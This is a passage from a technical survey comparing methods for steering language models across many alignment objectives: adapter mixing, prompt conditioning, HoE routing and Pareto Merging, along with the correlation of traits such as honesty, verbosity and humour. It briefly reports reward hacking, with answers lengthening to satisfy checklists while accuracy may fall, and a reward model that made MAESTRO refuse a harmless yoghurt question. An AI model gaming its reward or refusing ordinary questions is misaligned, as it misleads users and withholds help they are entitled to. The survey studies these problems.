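Lee and colleagues conclude that a single model can cover the trade-offs when it reads λ from the prompt. In the LambdaMix study, prompt conditioning barely responded to λ. The two versions differ in almost every respect:

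| | MAESTRO | Prompt conditioning in the LambdaMix study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 after supervised tuning | Olmo 3 and three Qwen models |
| Wording | Percentages and a description of each objective | Decimal weights and labels such as "pku_helpfulness" |
| Training preferences | Chosen by the adversary | Not stated |
| Training method | PPO | Group-relative, with normalised rewards |
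| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Answers used for training | About 30,000 | 32,000 |

Neither the amount of training data, which was nearly the same, nor a general failure to learn can explain the difference. On Qwen3.5-9B, prompt conditioning at equal weights scored 5.380 for helpfulness and 8.164 for harmlessness, while the specialist for that preference scored 5.040 and 7.747. The model improved on both objectives, but by nearly the same amount for every user.

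Wording probably matters. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions and left only the percentages, MAESTRO lost coverage at the extremes, most of all on humour–helpful. Their description of humour specifies brief, casual replies, while the one for helpfulness specifies thorough, detailed ones. This gives the model much more information than a label and a decimal would, so it can produce different answers for different weights before training starts. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the difference.

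The learning rate may also contribute. Lee and colleagues found that changing it lengthened or shortened MAESTRO's front, and the lowest rate they tried was five times the one in the LambdaMix study. LambdaMix's larger adapter multiplier, 16 instead of 2, would offset part of that difference if the prompt-conditioned version used it too.

How well prompt conditioning works also depends on the starting model. Its harmlessness span was 0.379 on Qwen3.5-9B but 1.205 on Qwen3.6-27B, closer to LambdaMix's 1.684 on the same model. Lee and colleagues found something similar with MO-ODPO, which also writes λ into the prompt but learns from pairs of answers. Its fronts stayed collapsed on Llama 2, although its developers had reported a wide front with a larger model and full fine-tuning. So prompt conditioning isn't reliable by itself, even in the study that recommends it.

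The two studies also measure fronts differently. Lee and colleagues report hypervolume and the result for the worst-served preference but no spans or reversals, so MAESTRO has no figure to compare with LambdaMix's 1.931. Their objectives also conflicted strongly. Before this training, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked pairs of answers the same way only 26% of the time. In the LambdaMix study, the model for equal weights beat all the specialists on both scores, including those trained for only one objective. This suggests a weaker conflict, in which a model can score well while treating every user alike.

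Adapter mixing has a built-in advantage in that situation. Under plain gradient descent, an update at λ = (1, 0) changes only the first adapter and leaves the model for (0, 1) unchanged. With prompt conditioning, the two preferences share one adapter and their prompts differ by a few characters, so an update for one also changes the answers for the other, and the model has to learn to separate them. Clear descriptions and a strong conflict between rewards make this easier, which would explain why prompt conditioning worked in MAESTRO but not in the LambdaMix study.

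To test this explanation, researchers could train LambdaMix and MAESTRO's prompt on the same model, tuning each method's learning rate separately, and report both methods' spans and reversals. They could also combine the two methods, since an adversary can choose preferences for mixed adapters as easily as for prompts.

The choice matters more with dozens of objectives. Thirty LambdaMix adapters for Qwen3.5-9B would have about 199 million parameters, which is manageable. But LambdaMix has no trainable part that all preferences share, so balanced preferences could slow its training, as they probably did for Pareto manifold learning with twenty tasks, although the AdamW optimiser would offset much of this. A prompt adds no parameters, but the model would have to distinguish 3% honesty from 6% honesty in a list of thirty percentages. Karouzos and Aletras leave more than two objectives to future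 work.

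## Language-model systems tested on more than ten objectives

HoE, the adapter-routing system that beat LambdaMix on one model out of four, has the largest claimed number of objectives. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 16 objectives, 200 preferences and 8 benchmarks, compared with 14 objectives and 6 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Both objective counts are totals across separate experiments, and no single HoE model traded off more than five.

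The 16 objectives also cover fewer than 16 distinct qualities. The list includes both "helpful" and "helpfulness", and "DeBERTa", "reward" and "cost" are named after the models that compute the scores.

### How HoE combines adapters

A developer builds and uses HoE in five steps:

1. Take one specialist model per objective, all tuned from the same base model, and subtract the base weights from each specialist's weights.
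2. Compress each difference into a low-rank adapter by singular value decomposition.
3. Merge the differences in a few chosen proportions, such as equal thirds, and compress the results into further adapters. The merging method strengthens changes that several objectives share and suppresses changes that conflict.
4. Train routers, each for one fixed preference vector. A router is a set of small linear layers that read the model's internal state at each token and score the nearby adapters.
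5. When a user supplies λ, find the m adapters and routers with the closest preference vectors, write λ as a weighted average of those vectors, and use the same weights to combine their contributions.

Suppose HoE has adapters for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, plus one router for equal weights. For λ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three closest to λ are the router, the helpfulness adapter and the harmlessness adapter. The router gets a weight of 0.6, which supplies 0.2 for each objective. The helpfulness adapter gets 0.3 and the harmlessness adapter gets 0.1.

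Panacea uses the same weights for every token of a reply, but HoE's routers can change the mixture at each token. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks what to tell a friend who wears heavy make-up. The helpfulness adapter influences the opening words most, and the other two have more influence later. The adapters for mixtures also let HoE approximate a curved path through parameter space with several straight segments, while Panacea has only one flat surface.

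The closest preference vectors can't always be averaged to match the one a user requests. Suppose there are two objectives, and the available vectors give the first a weight of 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. If a user requests 0.72, the two closest vectors have weights of 0.7 and 0.5, and no weighted average of those reaches 0.72.

### What HoE costs as objectives are added

Only the routers need training, because the adapters stay frozen and the last step has no trainable parameters. Li and colleagues train each router by reinforcement learning with a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation. Training for three objectives on a 7-billion-parameter model took two runs of 3.2 hours on four GPUs.

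The HoE paper calls the method "predominantly training-free" because developers can download specialists that others have trained. Finding one to download is realistic for helpfulness or mathematics but less so for an objective like formality. Training a specialist from scratch took 42 hours on the same four GPUs, so training thirty would take 1,260 hours.

Storage grows faster than Panacea's because the adapters are much larger. Li and colleagues found that a rank of 256 was enough in practice, and that 128 was enough for assistant tasks. At rank 256, an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Llama has about 640 million parameters. Thirty single-objective adapters and one for equal weights would have about 20 billion, nearly three times as many as the model they adjust. Panacea's adapter for thirty objectives would have about 95 million. The published total for three objectives, 7.64 billion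 parameters, is enough for the model and only about one rank-256 adapter. That setup uses four adapters, so the figure probably assumes lower ranks.

With three active experts, HoE took 1.23 times as long to generate text as the base model alone. Li and colleagues extrapolate from this speed measurement, not from a test with 12 objectives, that HoE could handle at least 12 before the time doubles. The same linear extrapolation gives about 3.3 times the base model's time for 30 objectives.

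### HoE on five objectives

The five-objective test used HelpSteer, a data set with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Reward models trained on those ratings scored the answers. HoE had six adapters and one router. Li and colleagues compared it with a rewarded soup, multi-objective decoding (MOD) and Rewards-in-Context, but did not run Panacea.

The published results include scores on each objective for three preference vectors, each with five non-zero weights. The first vector gives each objective a weight of 0.2. The third gives complexity and verbosity a third each and the other three objectives a ninth each. This table shows the average score at equal weights, the weighted score at the third vector, and how much the complexity and verbosity scores changed between the two vectors. The weighted scores and changes are calculated from the published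 results.

| Method | Average, equal weights | Weighted score, third vector | Change in complexity | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoE | 62.1 | 55.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 61.1 | 54.0 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| MOD | 60.0 | 53.8 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Soup | 58.2 | 51.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 |

HoE had the best overall scores but responded least to λ. Using its equal-weight model regardless of λ would have given a weighted score of 54.6 at the third vector, still higher than any baseline's. Most of its lead therefore came from a model that was better across preferences, as with LambdaMix's fixed control.

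Li and colleagues also tested putting 60% of the weight on each objective in turn, which is closer to what many users would ask for. But they report only one overall score per preference, so the results don't show whether the favoured objective improved. Using five routers instead of three raised three of the six scores by 0.3 to 0.5 and left the rest unchanged.

HoE's results on three objectives were also uneven. Li and colleagues compared it with PARM and other methods on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using two sets of prompts that none of the methods had trained on. HoE came first in 11 of 14 comparisons, including all six with a single objective. On one prompt set, however, it scored lower than all seven other methods for helpfulness and harmlessness combined. It scored 0.66, compared with 0.95 for PARM and 0.63 for the untuned model.

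### Pareto Merging on eight image tasks

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, also start from finished specialists, but they train one small structure that covers every λ. For each weight matrix, the merged model is

W(λ) = W₀ + c₁V₁ + … + cₘVₘ + A(λ₁G₁ + … + λₘGₘ)B

Vᵢ is the difference between specialist i and the base model, and the merging coefficients cᵢ are the same for every user. A and B are thin matrices, and each Gᵢ is a small r × r matrix. The part that depends on λ has the same form as PARM's bilinear adapter. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and each additional objective adds 256. After training, the developer can sum the first terms and discard the specialists.

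The method needs no labelled data. One version trains the merged model's weights to stay close to each specialist's weights, in proportions that depend on λ. The other uses unlabelled images and rewards confident predictions on each task, because a confident image classifier is usually accurate. Both draw λ at random and use smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. Neither training goal is easy to apply to chat traits. A language model can assign high probability to its next word without being funny, so a developer would probably still need a reward model for each trait.

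In their largest test, Chen and Kwok merged eight image classifiers, for tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and textures. Merging without λ gave an average accuracy of 80.1%, and Pareto Merging with equal weights gave 84.9%. Before merging, the eight classifiers averaged 90.5% on their own tasks. Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work.

To test control, Chen and Kwok gave each task half the weight in turn and measured its accuracy. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *From Parameter to Representation*, later repeated the test with all the weight on one task. They compared Pareto Merging with their own method, ReACT, which leaves the merged model alone and corrects its final features with a matrix that depends on λ. These are average accuracies on the favoured task:

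| Weight on the favoured task | Pareto Merging | ReACT |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (equal weights) | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| 100% | 82.7% | 88.6% |

With Pareto Merging, giving one task all the weight produced lower accuracy on that task, on average, than weighting all tasks equally. Accuracy on cars fell from 74.2% with equal weights to 59.9% when cars got all the weight. The choice of training preferences may explain this, since fewer than one in a million uniform draws over eight tasks gives any task at least 90% of the weight. All eight weights were non-zero in the equal and half-weight tests, so the good average accuracy in those tests did not reveal how poorly the method handled single-task preferences.

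### Thousands of text domains

Ablin, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Soup-of-Experts*, divided a large web crawl into 4,096 domains by grouping similar documents. A small network takes one weight per domain and outputs 128 coefficients, which mix 128 sets of expert parameters with one shared set to form a language model with 110 million parameters. Each training step draws random domain weights and samples text from the domains in those proportions.

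The average loss on a text mixture is the weighted sum of the losses on its domains, so this is formally Pareto set learning with linear scalarisation and 4,096 objectives. Ablin and colleagues keep their random draws from crowding near the centre of the simplex by first picking a few domains and then drawing random weights for those alone.

Many different weight vectors must produce the same model, because 4,096 weights are reduced to only 128 coefficients. This is acceptable when many domains are similar, and the number of experts need not grow with the number of objectives. Thirty chat traits might also share a smaller set of adapters. However, Ablin and colleagues found that low-rank experts used parameters less efficiently than fewer full-size ones. They trained their models from scratch, so this may not apply to fine-tuning.

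The evaluation measured next-word loss on 16 text collections, including legal opinions, emails and computer code, so it tested prediction rather than behaviour. A model can usually tell from the preceding text whether it is reading code or an email, so it can learn to predict both well. A chatbot that has to be both formal and funny can't avoid a conflict between objectives this way, because both apply to the same reply.

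### How many behaviours at once?

This table covers the language-model tests with the most objectives:

| System | Objectives at once | Most non-zero weights tested | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoE | 5 answer qualities | 5 | Learned reward models |
| Panacea | 10 chat traits | 4 | Loss on example answers |
| Soup-of-Experts | 4,096 text domains | Set by each test collection | Next-word loss |

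Panacea's ten traits are therefore the largest set of behaviours in these tests. One arXiv query for papers since June 2025 returned eight results, and none was confirmed to include a larger test, but the search was too narrow to rule one out.

### Adding an objective later

A developer who starts with ten traits will probably want an eleventh. The designs differ in how much they can keep:

| Design | What a new objective needs |
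|---|---|
| Panacea, PARM, Pareto Merging | A new joint training run |
| Rewarded soup | One specialist |
| HoE | One specialist, compressed into an adapter, and possibly new routers |
| ReACT | One specialist and a new correction matrix |
| Soup-of-Experts | No training if a mixture of existing domains resembles the new one |

When an objective is added to HoE, each old preference vector gains a zero, so (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the existing adapters and routers still work. But the old routers learned to choose only among the old adapters, so they never select the new one. Until the developer trains another router or merges another mixture, the new adapter contributes only through simple averaging, as in a soup. Li and colleagues argue from the design that HoE is easy to extend, but in their experiments they built each system with all its objectives from the start.

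ReACT needs very little computation for the update. Wu and colleagues report that preparing its corrections for eight tasks takes 0.056 GPU hours, compared with 2.00 for Pareto Merging. Pareto Merging has to repeat its training whenever the set of specialists changes, and so does MAP (Li et al., 2025), which estimates the Pareto front from a sample of merged models. ReACT has a separate correction for each task, but the corrections depend on the merged model, so they all need recalculating if the developer also merges the new specialist into that model.

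Models that read λ from the prompt usually also need retraining when an objective is added. In MOC, the method from *One Model for All* (2026), a longer preference vector changes both the prompt and the training goal. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of models instead of a single adjustable model. After an objective is added, the existing portfolio would still suit users who give that objective no weight, but other users might need new models.

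Retraining a whole system can take less compute than adding one module. Panacea took about 89 GPU hours to learn ten traits, so eleven would take about 98 at the same rate, while one HoE specialist took 168. The comparison is rough because Panacea learned from example answers and the specialist learned from rewards, which takes longer. Modules have a clearer advantage when traits are added repeatedly. A developer who built up to thirty traits one at a time, retraining from scratch each time, would train on 465 trait data sets in total, compared with 30 using modules.

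A module trained alone also lacks the benefit of joint training. Freezing thirty LambdaMix adapters and training a thirty-first in mixtures with them might preserve some of that benefit, but nobody has tested this. The developer would still have to check the new trait against each of the thirty old ones.

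## Whether honesty, verbosity and humour are separate, measurable objectives

A list of thirty named traits may contain far fewer than thirty separate objectives to trade off. Some duplicates are obvious, like those in HoE's list, but others are harder to spot because they have different names. If two scores always rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing for the user.

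### The effective number of objectives

To look for duplicates, a developer can score a large sample of answers on all m objectives and calculate the correlation between every pair of scores. The results form an m × m matrix. Its eigenvalues, μ₁ to μₘ, are the variances along m uncorrelated combinations of the standardised scores, and they always add up to m. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of objectives:

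effective number = (μ₁ + … + μₘ)² / (μ₁² + … + μₘ²)

Uncorrelated scores have eigenvalues of 1, which gives m. Identical scores have one eigenvalue of m and the rest zero, which gives 1.

If ten objectives all correlate at 0.8 with one another, their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, for the combination in which every score rises together. The other nine eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The ten eigenvalues sum to 10 and their squares sum to 67.6, so the effective number of objectives is 10²/67.6, or about 1.5.

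Adding more objectives of the same kind barely raises it:

| Correlation between every pair | 10 objectives | 30 objectives | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 23.3 | 100 |

Noisy scores inflate the effective number of objectives. If ten scores measured the same quality but half of each score's variance was random error, they would correlate at 0.5 and the effective number would be 3.1 instead of 1. The ratio can also hide small but real differences. If two scores correlate at 0.8 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them still has a standard deviation of 0.63, which may matter to some users.

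### How answer qualities move together

The HelpSteer data sets contain human ratings of chatbot answers on five attributes. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) report these correlations with helpfulness. The last column gives the agreement between annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
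|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

In the first data set, the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points. The HelpSteer2 correlations limit the effective number of attributes to 3.4 out of five, and any correlation among the four besides helpfulness would lower it further.

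Near-duplicate attributes also distort the preference vector. A user who gives each of the five attributes a weight of 0.2 puts 40% of the total on helpfulness and correctness, which are almost the same score. Song (2026) warns in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that keeping many objectives separate makes training slower and less stable, so merging these two would help training too.

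The correlations depend on which models wrote the answers. HelpSteer2 used stronger models, whose answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so differences in coherence explained less. A developer therefore can't rely on a correlation matrix computed from an older model's answers.

More recent work starts from people's choices instead of a fixed list of attributes. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices between two chatbot answers. They grouped its 4,469 distinct explanations into categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the choices. These cover more than 89% of the explanations. Clarity appeared in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. When 50 people judged why someone had preferred an answer, they picked "other reasons" only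 8% of the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as capturing over 89% of the variation in preferences, but they measured how many labels the categories cover, not how much variance they explain. The 21 categories could still overlap heavily. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), some named dimensions of preferences over chatbot answers do overlap heavily. Practicality scores 0.38 and authenticity 0.40 on a scale from 0 (redundant) to 1 (uncorrelated with the other dimensions).

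*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) finds uncorrelated directions in the numerical representations of preferred and rejected answers, and uses each direction as a reward in place of named traits. According to a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first direction reflects the majority's preference and later ones are more specialised. The method yields as many directions as the representation has entries, often thousands, so their number doesn't show how many distinct preferences people have.

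A short list of general qualities can also leave out what individuals want. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), people chose the answer that best fit a particular user, and their choices correlated little with any of the five HelpSteer2 attributes.

### Correlated scores can still conflict

Two objectives can correlate strongly across existing answers and still conflict in training. Suppose five answers have these scores for correctness and brevity: (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6), (7, 9) and (9, 7). The correlation is 0.86 because some answers are better than others on both objectives. But the last two answers dominate the rest, and moving from (7, 9) to (9, 7) loses a point of brevity for each point of correctness gained. Training pushes a model towards the Pareto front, where it can improve one objective only by worsening the other.

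In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that complexity and verbosity correlate positively with helpfulness across HelpSteer's annotated answers. But when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model using three existing ways to choose training labels, its scores rose mainly on complexity and verbosity and fell on helpfulness or correctness. A reward model, not the annotators, gave these scores, which may explain part of the difference.

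They also counted how often two or more objectives favoured different answers in a pair. If K objectives ranked answers independently, this would happen in a share 1 − 2¹⁻ᴷ of pairs:

| Data set | Objectives | Conflicting pairs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 50–60% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 29–44% | 87.5% |
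| HelpSteer | The five attributes above | 58–80% | 93.8% |

The four UltraFeedback scores, including honesty, mostly agree. Vu and colleagues' selection method favours pairs where the scores conflict, so they probably agree even more often in ordinary pairs. However, one reward model produced all four scores, which may make them look more alike than they are.

With a trained Pareto set model, a developer can measure conflict directly by scoring each corner model on all 30 objectives and subtracting the equal-weight model's scores. In the resulting 30 × 30 table, similar rows suggest duplicate objectives, and negative entries show conflicts.

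### Verbosity

A program can count words, but verbosity also depends on how much detail the user asked for. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) instructs its AI judge to treat complexity and verbosity as descriptive properties, "not targets to maximize". A preference weight shows how much an objective matters, not how much of the quality a user wants. For a user who likes medium-length answers, the objective needs a target length, such as 150 words, and a score that falls as answers get further from it.

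Verbosity has a near-zero correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but people may still care about it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators mentioned length or detail in 31% of their written reasons. Some people want more and others want less, so their preferences can cancel out in an average.

Length also affects scores for other traits. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, and after adjusting for which model wrote them, ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of additional length. People also perceived longer answers as more factual, but the density of names and numbers had almost no association with perceived factuality. The answers date from 2023 and had a median of only 57 words, so the effect may be weaker for today's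 longer answers.

AI judges favour long answers too, as Song notes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training as they satisfied more items on a checklist. Longer answers contain more claims, any of which may be wrong. The link is only a correlation, but it suggests that a checklist score can rise while accuracy falls.

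If an honesty scorer favours longer answers, raising the weight on honesty also makes answers longer. The user then sees a conflict between honesty and brevity that comes partly from the scorer. A separate verbosity score may not solve this, because *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) finds that multi-attribute reward models can give different verbosity scores to answers that should score alike. A developer could subtract the part of each trait's score that length predicts, but this would also penalise answers that need to be long.

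### Humour

Taste in humour varies with the person and the subject. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humour hardly mattered in choices about computing, but was one of the most distinctive preferences in the arts and humanities. In Open Assistant, an older data set that Wang and colleagues analysed for HelpSteer, humour had a correlation of −0.099 with overall quality. This average could combine a positive correlation in stories with a negative one in business letters. A single humour weight for all conversations would therefore suit few users, even if the scorer were perfect.

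The instructions to annotators also matter. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the guidelines told annotators to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mention stylistic factors such as politeness or empathy. Such data would give a reward model little evidence about what people find funny.

Averaging scores from more judges measures the group's taste in humour more reliably. If two people's scores correlate at 0.2, averaging 16 people's scores gives a reliability of 0.8. Even so, an individual user may find jokes that score well annoying. The user's own ratings would be more relevant, but few users will rate enough jokes to train a reward model.

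### Honesty

A rater comparing two answers usually can't tell whether a confident claim is true, or whether the model had reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with their views. Preference labels for honesty may therefore reward confidence or flattery.

Honesty scores can also be hard to separate from correctness. Vu and colleagues asked models whether a banana or a cabbage is clothing. One model said a banana is, and scored −2 for honesty and 21 for truthfulness. Another said neither is, and scored 89 for honesty and 88 for truthfulness. Questions with obvious answers can't show whether the honesty score measures anything besides correctness. A better test would use questions that the model can't answer reliably, so that a lucky guess would be correct but less honest than admitting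 uncertainty.

A weighted sum lets a model make up for deceiving users by telling better jokes, a trade few users would want. With two equally weighted objectives, a gain of more than one point on the other objective outweighs a one-point loss of honesty. With thirty, gains of about 0.035 points on each of the other 29 are enough. Each added trait makes honesty easier to outweigh unless honesty's weight stays fixed.

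### Limits or weights

A developer can instead treat honesty as a requirement. Training would then maximise the weighted sum of the other objectives while keeping the honesty score at or above a set minimum. If that score is an average over conversations, a model could meet a minimum of 99% while deceiving the user in one conversation out of 100. A stricter design checks each answer for honesty and withholds the other rewards from any answer that fails.

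*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this stricter design for conciseness on reasoning problems. It trains a conciseness specialist with a reward that depends on the final answer being correct, so a short wrong answer can't score well. This works because a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Open conversations rarely have a known solution, and a limit based on a biased honesty scorer would let through long, confident falsehoods.

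The case for limits is strongest where a user's choice could harm someone else. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users of an adjustable model like LambdaMix could lower the weight on harmlessness and get more harmful answers. They recommend that developers test the settings before deployment and restrict them where necessary. A minimum weight on harmlessness is easy to enforce, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum harmlessness score. Developers also can't test every combination of thirty weights, so a limit on the answers themselves is more dependable.

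The case for letting users set the weights is that people disagree and scorers make mistakes. In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, people rated each attribute's importance from 0 to 100. The ratings for safety had a standard deviation of 25.1, compared with 16.2 for factuality and 14.3 for helpfulness. A fixed safety limit would therefore go against more people's stated priorities than a fixed factuality limit would. A limit that users couldn't change would also impose the scorer's errors on everyone. For example, a harmlessness reward model led MAESTRO to refuse a question about yoghurt.

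A large number of limits would also be hard to meet together. If 90% of a model's answers met each limit, independently of the others, about 35% would meet ten limits at once and about 4% would meet thirty. Limits seem most practical for a few requirements, such as honesty and preventing serious harm, with adjustable weights for style.

### The cost of labels

If annotators judge each objective separately, the number of ratings needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 answers, with an average of 3.41 annotators each, so its five attributes took about 364,000 ratings. Thirty attributes would take about 2.2 million. Wang and colleagues discarded about half of the annotations they collected for HelpSteer2, mainly to improve agreement.

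Vu and colleagues' method, OGC-DPO, chooses which objective to ask about as well as which pair of answers to label. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. For each pair, the program calculates q, the probability that the model's current preferences favour the first answer.
3. A small adapter for each objective k estimates pₖ, the probability that an annotator would favour the first answer on that objective.
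4. The program scores each combination of pair and objective by |q − pₖ|, multiplied by how much the resulting update would differ from earlier updates for that objective.
5. It requests the 300 most useful labels, one at a time, and trains the model and the adapters on them.

For example, if q is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.9 for honesty and 0.55 for humour, the first factors are 0.4 and 0.05 respectively, so the program would probably query only honesty. The first round uses random labels because the adapters have no training data yet.

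Six rounds used 1,800 labels, about 2% of the 90,000 needed to label every candidate pair on five objectives. These are the average rewards for the 9-billion-parameter model, and the scales differ between rows:

| Number of objectives | Random labels | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.37 | 10.72 |
| 4 | 79.69 | 80.01 |
| 5 | 69.46 | 69.55 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and data set, but with five objectives its lead was smaller than the variation between evaluation seeds. Vu and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, so the results show that OGC-DPO uses a fixed budget better, but not how many labels it saves. They also used reward models in place of human annotators.

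With thirty objectives, the same budget would provide only 60 labels each, including ten from the random first round. The estimates of pₖ might then be too poor to guide the selection. If annotators can rate all thirty traits after reading an answer once, choosing objectives separately would also reduce their work by less than it reduces the number of labels.

### Stating or inferring thirty weights

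People find it hard to turn their priorities into weights. Participants in Chen and colleagues' data rated helpfulness, factuality, fluency and safety at 80 or more on average. Dividing the seven average ratings by their sum gives weights between 10% and 16%, close to the 14% each objective would get if all were weighted equally. With thirty objectives, the average weight would be 3.3%, and few people could say whether formality should get 3% or 5%.

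Stated priorities also predict only some of what people reward. Participants who said an attribute mattered gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. Their priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, which the survey hadn't asked about, but their written comments did. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would reward length about 6 points less, roughly enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers.

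A system can instead infer the weights from choices. If rᵢ is the score for objective i, a simple model of the probability that a user prefers answer a to answer b is

σ(w₁[r₁(a) − r₁(b)] + … + wₘ[rₘ(a) − rₘ(b)])

where σ is the same function as in direct preference optimisation. The system fits the weights w to the user's past choices, and if they are all positive, it can rescale them to sum to one. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* similarly adapts the weights on its reward directions to a small set of examples.

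In the best case, each choice halves the remaining possibilities, so 16 choices could identify any of the 40,920 preference vectors on the thirty-objective grid with steps of 0.25. Real choices are much noisier than this assumes. Near-duplicate objectives also make individual weights harder to identify, although dividing weight wrongly between them matters less.

Inference has so far added little in practice. Chen and colleagues had data from a median of six conversations per person and estimated individual weights poorly. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11 points. VISTA succeeded with about eight survey questions, which is more encouraging, but it predicted opinions, not preferences between chatbot answers.

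Written instructions may be a more practical input. *PRISM-X* (2026) extracts opposing preferences, such as warm versus impersonal, from instructions that people wrote for an AI, and groups them into six clusters, a number its researchers chose. A developer could start every user at a well-tested default and let a request such as "be shorter" change one or two weights, so the user would never have to set the other 28.
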